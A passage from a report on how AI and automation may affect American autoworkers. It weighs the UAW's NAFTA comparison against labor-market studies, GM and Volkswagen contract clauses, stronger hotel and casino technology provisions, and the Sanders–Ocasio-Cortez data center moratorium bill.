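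Autor told Mounk that there is "plenty of physical, hands-on work that will require labor for decades", and gave medicine, education and the trades as examples. Work in these fields varies much more from hour to hour than work at an assembly line station, so an electrician can take more comfort from this forecast than someone who installs seats there.

### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best economy-wide evidence from the second half of 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same employers every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using the same ratings as the Economic Innovation Group, and compares employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

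The study found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths, while rising about 10 percent in the other three. The study therefore puts young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

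This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as a collaborator.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this, with good reason. Exposed occupations were already on a different path around the pandemic. In a version of the analysis that follows firms from 2018, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so the true figure could be zero. The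 education adjustment may remove the effect of a separate problem in the job market for graduates, or part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

The study offers little evidence about factory workers, although manufacturing accounts for about 23 percent of its records. Machine operators and electromechanical assemblers are in the least exposed fifth, and welders, machinists and electricians are in the next fifth. Most factory workers are therefore in the comparison group, along with cooks and nursing assistants. If robots were eliminating jobs for young machine operators, the comparison group would grow more slowly and the measured damage from AI would be smaller. The main sample also leaves out any firm that closed before June 2026, so it would miss the kind of loss people in Janesville remember.

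These ratings rank office jobs at a car company as more exposed to AI than jobs on the assembly line. Industrial and mechanical engineers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and inspectors are in the second most exposed fifth. That fits what GM is doing with cameras and weld checks, but most people picture something different when Fain warns about robots.

Other studies from the same months also found no mass layoffs, but estimates of how much AI has reduced hiring differ. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations weren't losing jobs faster than others, but they were taking longer to find new ones. This is an early sign that it may be getting harder for educated workers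 to escape a shock by finding new jobs, as they did during the China shock.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The result held when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

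These findings conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in the survey but is missing from the programming jobs in the payroll data. The household survey is also much smaller, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that this limits the study of narrow age groups by AI exposure.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a paper from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimates that the United States is short 1.5 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, and would have about 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimated shortfall depends on the assumption that the earlier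 trend would have continued, and the paper mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

So far, AI's measurable effects have fallen mainly on young people seeking office jobs. Employers in the wider economy are still hiring and added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Fain's warning that AI will "finish the job" in manufacturing may still prove right, but the national employment figures don't yet support it.

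### How fast the losses would come

Autor thinks the speed of the China shock caused much of its damage. According to figures he gave Mounk, American manufacturing lost about 4 million jobs in seven years, and Chinese imports caused an important part of that loss. Many of these jobs would have disappeared anyway, but over a couple of decades, giving older workers time to retire and younger ones time to choose other work.

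NAFTA's tariff cuts followed a published timetable. A shoe worker in 1994 could look up the year when the tariff on Mexican shoes would reach zero. AI has no timetable or equivalent end point, because the models keep improving. A company can also put a new system on every office computer in weeks, though reorganizing the work around it takes longer.

Robots take longer to deploy, since somebody has to build, install and train each one. A carmaker could add them as workers leave. If 4 percent of a plant's workers retire or quit each year, the company could eliminate about a fifth of the jobs in five years without laying anyone off. By contrast, when Stellantis idled its Belvidere plant, all production there stopped.

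Gradual automation would hurt Fain's current members less than a plant closure, but it would keep their children from being hired at the plant, much as robots kept young workers out of German factories. A town can lose a generation of good jobs this way without any layoffs, which leaves workers no single event to organize a protest around.

### Who receives the gains

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also compares AI to trade but draws the opposite conclusion from Fain. In Apollo's *Is AI the New China Shock* (2026), he writes that AI is "following the same playbook" as Chinese imports. Jobs disappeared in the industries exposed to those imports, but national unemployment stayed low because services, exports and companies that used cheap Chinese parts all grew. Slok expects AI to create opportunities that will "more than replace jobs lost today", and points out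 that half of the job growth since 1980 came in occupations that didn't exist then.

Slok has also argued that cheaper work can lead to more of it (Rogelberg 2026, *The gains will be substantial*). For example, AI has automated parts of medical imaging, yet the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade. This can happen when a lower price makes buyers want much more of something. The effect is unlikely to save many jobs in a car plant, because assembly labor is a small part of a car's price.

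Low unemployment is weaker evidence than Slok suggests, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, as many did in the towns worst hit by Chinese imports. Autor told Social Science Bites (2025) that even where jobs returned, "it's not really the same people doing them", and that lower prices were "not even remote compensation" for the people displaced. Fain's members could therefore end up worse off even if Slok's forecast for the country is correct.

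Two months later, Slok co-wrote a study that makes this optimism harder to sustain. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do. It found no effect on employment, but estimated that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell 6.7 percent after 2023. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter and insignificant for top earners. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

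If that is right, it is close to Fain's complaint. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse in the ADP records, where employment adjusted and base pay hardly changed. The two studies measure both exposure and pay differently, and it is too early to rely heavily on the wage result.

There are some signs of the gains. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a calculation by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian that annual productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most rose from 2.2 to 5.0 percent after 2022. Productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour, can rise because a company produces more or because it produces the same amount with fewer people. Only the first makes the country richer right away, since the second frees workers who may not find something else to do.

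Autor rejects the comparison that Slok accepts. AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock", Autor said on Possible's *David Autor on AI's impact on jobs, expertise, and labor markets* (2025), ten months before Slok's post. According to Rogelberg, Autor's reasons are that AI affects particular functions within many jobs instead of whole industries and regions, and that companies will experience it differently. Chinese competition was simply bad news for an American furniture maker, whereas AI makes many companies more productive. Autor still expects AI to displace workers, but says this will have "a very different texture".

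That contrast fits the China shock much better than it fits NAFTA's effect on the car industry. Chinese imports hurt both furniture makers and their employees. Under NAFTA, General Motors could gain by moving a job to Mexico while the worker who had held it lost. Robots would likewise benefit the company at its workers' expense. In terms of who gains, AI is therefore closer to NAFTA, Fain's example, than to the China shock, the example most economists use.

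Automating a plant may hurt a town less than moving production to Mexico. When production moves, the town loses the payroll, the orders for local suppliers and eventually the property taxes. If the company automates the existing plant, the town may keep the building and the jobs of the electricians and some of the assemblers. But the company might build its automated plant in Georgia, which would leave the old town no better off than if the work had gone to Mexico.

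Compensation paid from the gains would not repair all of the harm. "You cannot give someone back their injured self-esteem by writing them a check," Autor told Mounk. He added that people would rather have unions and decent wages than compensation, a view Fain would likely share.

### Who decides

Congress could have rejected NAFTA, and it could have prevented or at least slowed the China shock. The Dispatch recounts that in 2000, a year before China joined the World Trade Organization, Congress passed a law making low American tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. There will be no equivalent vote on AI, which is spreading through thousands of company decisions about which software to buy and which jobs to leave unfilled.

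NAFTA needed a vote in Congress and AI didn't, but this difference is easy to exaggerate. The vote didn't close any plants. It removed obstacles, and companies then decided one at a time what to move. AI faced no comparable obstacles, so companies can adopt it unless a law or a contract stops them. NAFTA's opponents only had to defeat a bill, while people who want legal limits on AI have to pass one. That is much harder because a bill can fail at many points in Congress, so Fain's political task is more difficult than the one unions faced in 1993.

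Refusing the technology would also achieve less than rejecting NAFTA would have. If Congress had voted NAFTA down, the old tariffs would still have applied to every company importing from Mexico. But if only GM decides against robots, Hyundai can still use them in Georgia and sell cars to GM's customers. Even a national law against them would not bind a factory in China, although tariffs could keep its cars out.

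In car making, though, the decisions are more concentrated than in the economy as a whole. A few executives at each of the Detroit Three decide what equipment the plants buy. The union had no formal role when American officials negotiated NAFTA, but it will bargain directly with these companies in 2028.

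## What the union wants from employers: pay, hours and a say over machines

Fain repeated the NAFTA comparison on 16 June 2026, in his keynote speech to the UAW's constitutional convention in Detroit. He told delegates that "we are in a fight for humanity" and that AI threatened to "finish the job" NAFTA had begun. According to the Miami Herald, neither he nor Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, who had called for stronger protections the day before, made specific bargaining demands.

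His complaints suggest that the demands might concern pay, hours and control over the technology. He said that pay had not kept up with workers' productivity. He accused companies of using AI to make fewer people work "harder, faster, and longer hours", and warned that the technology could end up leading the person. A company could address one of these complaints and ignore the others. GM, for example, could raise everyone's pay and still let software control how they work.

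### A share of the gains

One way to check whether pay has kept up with productivity is to look at labor's share of income:

$$\text{labor's share}=\frac{\text{hourly pay and benefits}}{\text{value produced per hour}}$$

If pay and output both grow by 10 percent, labor's share of output stays the same, so a falling share means pay is growing more slowly than output. In American business outside farming, labor's share fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 54 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A worker whose pay and benefits are now $30 an hour would get about $35 if labor had kept its old share. The figures include executives' salaries, so most workers' share has probably fallen further.

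Fain has less support for his claim that productivity has soared in recent years. In manufacturing as a whole, output per hour has barely grown since the early 2010s. Carmakers made large gains earlier. According to figures Nassar gave the House, labor cost per unit in vehicle assembly fell 22 percent between 2000 and 2014, so output per hour must have grown about 28 percent relative to hourly labor cost. Much of the gap Fain describes therefore opened before factories made much use of AI. He came close to acknowledging this in June, when he called AI an "accessory to that crime".

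In October 2026 GM gave Fain a better argument by announcing a $20 billion stock buyback, in which a company buys its own shares, to the benefit of its shareholders. In a statement for the UAW (2026), Fain called buybacks "legalized mass looting" and said GM was investing only half as much in factories and equipment. He also blamed them for leaving 80 percent of GM's autoworkers without a pension. The timing doesn't fit, since GM stopped offering pensions to new factory workers in 2007 and went bankrupt two years later. But the buyback makes it harder for GM to argue that it can't afford pensions now. Divided among the roughly 46,000 UAW members who worked there in 2023, $20 billion would come to more than $400,000 each.

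GM already pays each of its UAW members about $1,000 for every $1 billion of profit it makes in North America. These payments total less than 5 percent of the profit, and only people who still work at GM get them. If GM added $1 billion to that profit by automating 5,000 jobs, each remaining member would get about $1,000 more, and the 5,000 people who lost their jobs would get nothing.

In 1948 GM and the UAW tied pay to productivity more directly by agreeing on a yearly raise, the "annual improvement factor", based on the long-run growth of national productivity. In return, the union accepted that better machines were a good thing. Workers got the raise even if their own plant hadn't become more productive. Reviving this raise would answer Fain's complaint about pay, but it wouldn't help workers replaced by robots.

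### A 32-hour week at the same pay

Shorter hours are a way of sharing the gains that can also save jobs. Fain argued for them before a Senate committee in March 2024, in testimony posted by the UAW (2026). He told the senators that his members never look back on their lives and wish they had worked more. He also said that productivity had risen 400 percent since the 40-hour week arrived in 1940, while the standard week hadn't changed. The UAW had asked for a 32-hour week in the 2023 strike but did not get it.

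The 400 percent figure is about right. Output per hour in American business is roughly five times what it was in 1947, when the official series begins. But hourly pay after inflation has roughly tripled over the same period, so workers received much of the gain as higher pay rather than shorter hours.

An autoworker on the UAW's average of $35.30 an hour earns $1,412 for 40 hours. To earn the same in 32 hours she needs about $44.13 an hour, or 25 percent more. If a car takes 20 hours of assembly labor, the labor cost rises from $706 to about $883. To bring it back to $706, workers would have to build the car in 16 hours, which means producing 25 percent more per hour. In general,

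$$\text{labor cost per car}=\frac{W}{h\,q}$$

where $W$ is weekly pay, $h$ is weekly hours and $q$ is the number of cars built per hour of labor. When $h$ falls by a fifth, $q$ has to rise by a quarter to keep the cost the same.

At 2 percent a year, productivity would take about 11 years to rise that far. If all the growth went into shorter hours, none would be left for raises above inflation. Fain's demands for more money and more time therefore compete, unless the company pays for one out of its profits.

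It might be able to. An extra $177 is about 0.35 percent of the price of a $50,000 car, but that counts only final assembly at one company. If labor throughout the supply chain made up half the price and every supplier also cut its hours, the cost of the car would rise by 12.5 percent.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested in 2026 that employers try a 32-hour week without cutting pay. The suggestion costs OpenAI little, since other employers would bear most of the expense, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss as a union fantasy. Office trials have mostly gone well. Most of the 61 organizations in a 2022 British trial kept the shorter week afterwards. Office workers can often make up the time by holding fewer meetings, but assembly workers can't because the line sets their pace. On a line that builds 60 cars an hour, cutting hours by a fifth means building a fifth fewer cars unless the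 company adds a crew or changes the machinery.

The closest precedent in car making comes from Germany, where Volkswagen cut the working week from 36 hours to 28.8 in 1994 to avoid about 30,000 layoffs. Workers gave up part of their annual pay in exchange. The shorter week probably saved jobs during the crisis, and Volkswagen lengthened it again in 2006.

Automation could make shorter hours easier to afford. A robot costs the company nearly as much idle as working, so a plant with many robots should run as many hours as possible. Two crews on 40 hours keep a plant open for 80 hours a week, while three crews on 32 hours keep it open for 96. The cost of the machines per car then falls by a sixth, provided the company can sell 20 percent more cars.

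A company could also keep everyone on 40 hours and pay time and a half for the hours beyond 32. The worker in the example would then earn about $1,942 a week, 37.5 percent more than before. Many autoworkers would be happy with that raise, but it would give nobody more free time and create no new jobs.

### Control over the work

The UAW objects in the preamble to its *Constitution of the International Union* (2022) that management organizes work to make the worker "an adjunct to the tool rather than its master". Fain adapted this passage on Capitol Hill. The union adds that such work, in an authoritarian workplace, robs people of their dignity as adults.

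This complaint applies even where nobody loses a job. Suppose a weld inspector used to decide for herself which parts looked doubtful, and now checks the ones the software flags. Her pay is the same, and the plant may well catch more bad welds. But she uses less of her own judgment, and if managers also use the data to time her, she works under closer supervision. Lear already has software that times each step on the factory floor. A union that cared about control would ask whether a worker can overrule the system, and whether the company can discipline her based on the system's data.

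The union also says workers have a right to take part in decisions that affect their lives before management makes them. This standard is demanding, because even six months' notice is too late if the company has already bought the robot.

Workers have a conflict of interest over new machines, as managers can point out, because they have good reason to block one that saves their employer money. Managers whose bonuses depend on cutting costs have a conflict of interest too. People on the line also know things that the machine's buyer may not, such as which clips tend to crack and why a hose keeps ending up in the wrong place.

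### What an employer must bargain over

American labor law gives the union only limited help with these demands. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", but neither side has to agree. Once a contract has expired and talks have reached a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally impose its final offer, and the union can strike. The employer can refuse to discuss any other subject, and the union can't lawfully hold up a contract over it.

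Employers must bargain over pay and hours, but they may not have to bargain over a decision to buy robots. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurrence that investment in labor-saving machinery lies "at the core of entrepreneurial control" and that the ruling created no duty to bargain over it. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court held that an employer need not bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, but it expressly left automation undecided. Whether an employer must bargain over a particular machine therefore depends on the facts, and a union that insists on bargaining may lose.

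The law on effects is clearer. An employer that is free to make a decision alone must still bargain over how it affects workers, and early enough for the talks to matter. If GM puts 50 cobots in a plant, the union can demand to negotiate over who loses a job and with what severance, who can transfer, and who trains for the new work, though by then GM may already have decided to buy the cobots.

A contract can give workers more or less than the law does. GM's 2023 national agreement with the UAW makes the methods, processes and means of manufacturing "solely and exclusively the responsibility of the Corporation". GM would surely point to that clause if the union tried to bargain over a robot while the agreement was in force.

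### The technology clauses in car contracts

GM must notify the local union in writing before it installs new technology, under a four-page "Statement on Technological Progress" in its settlement with the UAW (2023). The notice must come as far ahead as practicable and describe the equipment, its purpose and the expected installation date. A committee from the union and management then discusses the likely effects and plans training. GM should give notice when it first brings a technology into a plant, and again when a new generation or a new use of it would affect UAW members in a significantly different way. If the plant committee can't settle a dispute, either side can take it to a national committee and then into the grievance procedure.

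These rules are broad enough to cover AI, but they deal mainly with who does the work that remains. If UAW electricians have always maintained the conveyors, GM can't give the job to a nonunion engineer just because the conveyors now have smart sensors. An assembler whose station goes to a robot gets a warning and perhaps some training, but GM doesn't have to give a fixed number of days' notice, keep a fixed number of jobs or get the union's consent. The strike won large raises, but the two sides carried the technology statement over unchanged from 2019.

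The union has more power over the pace of work. The arbitrator for many other GM disputes, known as the Umpire, can't rule on how much work a job should require, so the two sides must settle that themselves. In 1998 the UAW struck two GM parts plants in Flint over production standards and other local issues, stopping nearly all of the company's assembly in North America. If GM uses AI to speed up the line, striking over production standards may be the best tool the union already has.

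All three Detroit companies also agreed in 2023 that the UAW could strike over plant closures. That right doesn't help when a plant stays open with half as many workers. An obvious demand for 2028 would be to extend the right to layoffs caused by automation, but Fain has not publicly made that demand.

The union's newest car contract covers about 3,200 workers at Volkswagen's plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee Volkswagen Workers Ratify Landmark Union Contract* (2026) reports that they approved it in February 2026 with 96 percent in favor. According to Labor Notes' *In Major Breakthrough, Volkswagen Auto Workers Reach Tentative Deal*, Volkswagen promised to keep the plant open until the contract ends in February 2030, unless conditions beyond its control force it to close. The company also promised enough production to sustain "a substantial portion" of existing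 union employment, and it can't outsource core union work without the union's agreement.

Volkswagen could automate the plant, employ fewer workers and still keep all three promises. The plant would stay open, replacing workers with robots in the same building isn't outsourcing, and the company could argue that 2,400 jobs are a substantial portion of 3,200. The union has no right to strike over the production promise. The UAW's summary of the deal lists "strong language" against unilateral job cuts, which might limit some automation, but the summary doesn't mention AI or robots.

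### Stronger clauses in hotels and casinos

Nevada's Culinary Union has some 60,000 members, most of them in Las Vegas hotels and casinos. It first won advance notice of new technology in 2018 and strengthened the clause in 2023. Casino companies must now give six months' notice and involve the union in choosing prototypes and vendors, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*. They must also offer training to affected workers. Anyone who still loses a job gets $2,000 for each year of service and six more months of health and pension benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reported that the agreement with Caesars explicitly covers AI and robotics.

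Ted Pappageorge, the Culinary Union's secretary-treasurer, explained in the union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers* that the clause's protections also apply if a technology starts replacing workers only after it has improved. This part of the clause suits AI particularly well, because a hotel might bring in a booking assistant that replaces nobody at first but improves until the hotel needs fewer clerks. GM's rules depend on GM introducing something new, so it is less clear that they would cover existing software that gets better.

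The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way* reports that, according to Pappageorge, the union invokes its technology protections "multiple times every month". That is good evidence that the clause works as a procedure, but it doesn't show how many jobs the clause has saved. The severance is probably too small to save many. Pappageorge told The Nevada Independent that someone with 20 years in a hotel would get $40,000. A company that cut the job of an autoworker earning $73,000 a year would save that much in wages in less than seven months. Volkswagen's contract offers about as much. Workers who leave under a voluntary program during an indefinite layoff get half their base pay for up to a year, or about $41,000 at the top production rate for 2030.

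Hotel workers in New York won a stronger say over technology in 2026. Their new contract, which runs until 2034, requires employers to give 120 days' notice and bargain before any change, according to the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security*. The old contract let employers introduce technology unilaterally, the same kind of right that GM still has.

Autoworkers would find this harder to win than hotel workers, because GM can build trucks in Mexico and a Manhattan hotel can't move. The threat to move production limits what the union can ask for on robots, just as it does on wages. NAFTA made that threat more credible, so it still weakens the union's bargaining position on AI, whether or not the two are alike.

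### Preparing for 2028

Fain went a little further in August 2026, when he told a summer school for members in the South that from now on all UAW contracts would include language to protect workers from AI, according to UAW Region 8 (2026). This is his firmest commitment on the subject so far, but it is vague enough that a clause like GM's existing one might satisfy it.

His re-election in October strengthened his position, but turnout was low. In These Times' *A Sweeping Reelection Victory for Shawn Fain and His Slate at UAW* reports that only about 10 percent of the union's million active and retired members returned ballots, so his two-thirds majority amounts to about 7 percent of eligible voters. Autoworkers who backed him talked mainly about pensions and health care in retirement, though some raised automation and job security. Gary Chynoweth, a leader of the reform network UAW Member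 Action, named "protection from A.I. layoffs" alongside retirement health care as a goal for 2028. After his swearing-in, Fain set out broader priorities, including a larger union and more power for workers (UAW, 2026). The union will have to weigh demands about AI against all of these in bargaining, and it is easier to rally strikers around a pension than a technology committee.

The first test may come earlier, at the farm and construction machinery maker Deere, whose UAW contract expires in October 2027. In August 2026 members there rejected a two-year extension with 4 percent annual raises and yearly bonuses of $3,000, and Fain said the offer had failed to address job security. Developers need Deere's machines to build data centers (Bomey, 2026, *UAW and Deere set to clash amid AI sales boom*). A strike could therefore slow data center construction, which gives the union some unusual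 leverage over AI.

The union has been preparing for a long strike in 2028. In June, delegates raised strike pay from $500 to $550 a week, according to Labor Notes' *Auto Worker Delegates Back Union's Fighting Direction at UAW Convention*. They also voted to keep dues at the current level until the strike fund reaches $1.3 billion, instead of cutting them when it reaches $850 million. If all 150,000 Detroit Three workers went on strike, strike pay would cost $82.5 million a week, so a fund of $850 million would last about ten weeks and one of $1.3 billion almost sixteen. Striking a few plants at a time, as the union did in 2023, would make the money last longer. The UAW (2026) reports that delegates also set aside $100 million for organizing and bargaining campaigns.

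Fain told the convention that he dreams of striking Ford until a university settles with its own UAW members. Federal law restricts strikes that pressure one employer over a dispute with another, and no-strike clauses in contracts like GM's are another obstacle. Unions can legally exert similar pressure by striking together when their contracts expire, which is why the UAW has urged other unions to align their contracts with 1 May 2028. It also asked Volkswagen for that date, but the company refused.

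### Most car plants have no union contract

Even an excellent contract with the Detroit automakers would not cover most of the industry. Nonunion producers now have nearly two-thirds of the market, according to *The UAW Needs a Strategy for the Future of Manufacturing* (Rinberg, 2026), and most parts makers are nonunion as well. Hyundai plans to put its humanoid robots to work in 2028 at a Georgia plant where the UAW has no contract.

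The union is trying to organize Mercedes and Hyundai in Alabama and Toyota in Kentucky and Alabama, but progress is slow. It lost a vote at Mercedes in 2024. At Volkswagen, it took about 650 days to get from a winning vote to a contract, compared with a national average of 461, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAW-Volkswagen Deal Presents Pivotal Win as Challenges Mount* (2026).

Union contracts influence other employers. After the 2023 strike, Volkswagen, Hyundai and Mercedes raised pay in plants where the UAW had no contract, hoping to keep the union out. They might match a pay raise again, but they are much less likely to copy a rule that makes them negotiate before installing a machine, since they have nobody to negotiate with.

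The AFT records Randi Weingarten asking why unions should settle a national issue "contract by contract". Her question is strong because only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union. A federal law could bind Hyundai as well as GM, so neither would lose business by treating its workers better. The best answer is that unions need to act before such a law passes. The Las Vegas and New York clauses already exist, and a contract can cover details that no national law would, such as who programs a particular robot.

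Critics on the left think the union is asking for too little. WSWS (2026), the socialist site that attacked the union's trade paper, argues that none of the union's recent contracts has slowed plant closures or layoffs, and notes that Volkswagen cut one of Chattanooga's three shifts in 2025. The claim about contracts is too sweeping, because nobody knows how many more jobs would have gone without them. But the contracts have failed badly in some cases. Stellantis, for example, promised in 2023 to reopen its Belvidere plant and still had not done so by the June convention.

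Rinberg argues that winning back pensions in 2028 would return union assembly workers roughly to where they stood before 2008, but there would be fewer of them and their pay would probably still be lower after inflation. Rinberg blames a long habit of collaboration between the union and management, and wants militant leaders on the shop floor who fight for control of production as well as for pay. GM's technology committee is a fair example of this collaboration, since the union has a seat and gets briefed but GM makes the decision.

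Rinberg recognizes that control of a single plant wouldn't be enough, because a worker-run factory would still have to compete with Hyundai's robots. Rinberg proposes collectively controlled manufacturing of affordable electric cars and public transit, with government orders that allow planning decades ahead. Unlike ordinary bargaining, this would relieve the pressure to automate or lose customers. But the government would have to keep buying through many changes of administration, a commitment the UAW can't win from GM.

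## What unions and politicians want from Congress

A federal law could protect workers in nonunion car plants, which UAW contracts don't cover. Unions and their allies in Congress are asking for two different kinds of law, one to stop companies from building data centers and one to regulate how employers use AI. A ban on new data centers wouldn't prevent GM from adding cobots at Factory Zero, and a law making GM negotiate before installing them wouldn't limit how many data centers OpenAI could build.

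### The moratorium bill

Three weeks before Fain's press conference, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a halt to data center construction. They wanted to "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The draft text of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, including those already under construction. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Twenty megawatts is enough for roughly 16,000 American homes. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez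 and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*), so few new ones would fall below the limit.

Existing data centers could keep running. The draft doesn't define "upgrading". This matters because a company can get much more computing from the same building by replacing old chips with new ones.

The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and affected communities could reject them.

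For workers, the laws would have to include policies "to prevent job displacement" and ensure that the public shares in the wealth AI companies generate. New data centers would also have to create union jobs, with apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for everyone on a construction project. The displacement condition is closest to Fain's concerns, but it is very vague. Read literally, it would require Congress to prevent every job loss due to AI, which no law could do, but a small training grant might satisfy a looser reading.

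A later Congress could also repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions, since one Congress can't bind the next. But the halt would give workers' allies leverage they lacked under NAFTA, when only the help for displaced workers needed renewing. AI companies can now build unless Congress stops them, but under the moratorium they would need a new law, which a determined minority in the Senate could block if it lacked protections for workers.

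### Fain has not publicly backed it

Neither Fain nor the UAW appears to have endorsed the bill. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, names National Nurses United, the flight attendants and the American Association of University Professors among the unions behind it. The UAW's southern region described the bill in *Senator Bernie Sanders Recognizes UAW Member Daughter at Press Conference* (2026) without taking a position. The UAW's (2026) recap of the main voting day at its June convention doesn't mention a moratorium, though it covers only that day.

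Fain's remarks mostly concern how employers use the technology. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Fain, in a conversation with Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, criticized the "corporate narrative" that companies should use technology to cut jobs and raise profits. Someone who shares that criticism could support or oppose a moratorium. The UAW also has members on both sides, since Deere workers build machines for data center sites and university workers may share the professors' objections.

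### What the AFL-CIO wants instead

The AFL-CIO has concentrated on rules for employers. Its president, Liz Shuler, listed some at a union summit on AI in March 2026: employers should not watch workers in the bathroom, take their data without consent or fire them "by app just because a machine told you to" (Weykamp 2026, in *Punching In*). Shuler has also cited as a model the Las Vegas casino contracts, which require advance notice of new technology.

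Shuler also wants workers involved before companies make their decisions. "Bring us to the table now, not after the fact," she told politicians in the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. She too draws a lesson from trade, telling Brady (2026) in *Can unions power the AI economy* that when trade laws sent production abroad, "we did not have a plan" and workers had no voice. Her comparison is milder than Fain's and easier to defend, because it doesn't require the same people to be behind both changes.

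The federation's main bill on bargaining rights has long been the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, which passed the House in 2021 but not the Senate. It would penalize employers who illegally fire organizers and lift the ban on secondary strikes, such as the one Fain imagines at Ford on behalf of university workers. It could help the UAW organize Hyundai, but it wouldn't settle whether an employer must bargain before buying a robot, a question the Supreme Court left open in 1981.

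Rules like these have a practical advantage in that they don't put construction workers out of work. The AFL-CIO's 65 unions include the building trades, and at its June convention in Minneapolis several leaders said they opposed a moratorium. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*). Delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech's profits and working people. Both sides could vote for that wording, but it gives members of Congress little guidance on the moratorium.

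The building trades have a lot to lose from the bill. According to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), union members do about a third of data center construction, three times their share of construction as a whole. Around 700 of them were working on a site for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, and would have to stop because the bill halts projects already under way. The electricians' union asked its members in May to lobby Congress against any ban, and by October it had joined other trades, OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight moratoriums.

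The AAUP, the professors' association, rejects "the false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology". The bill would require every data center built after the halt to create union jobs. But an electrician in Saline would lose work now in return for a promise of work later, so her union has good reason to be wary. Most of the jobs also end when the building is finished, so the trades depend on a steady supply of new projects.

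### The case against a halt

The Trump administration considers AI critical to the economy and national security, and wants to address public concerns without slowing growth. In its March 2026 framework, it asks Congress to protect children and intellectual property, keep electricity prices down, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. It also asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws", or override them with federal law, where the White House considers them too burdensome.

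The White House framework would preempt some state rules without putting workplace protections in their place. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) points out that the framework leaves out workplace safety and discrimination. Supporters of preemption usually argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules, which has some merit for a carmaker with plants in six states. Even Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who wants stronger protections, favors a national standard. But a national standard doesn't have to stop states from setting stricter rules.

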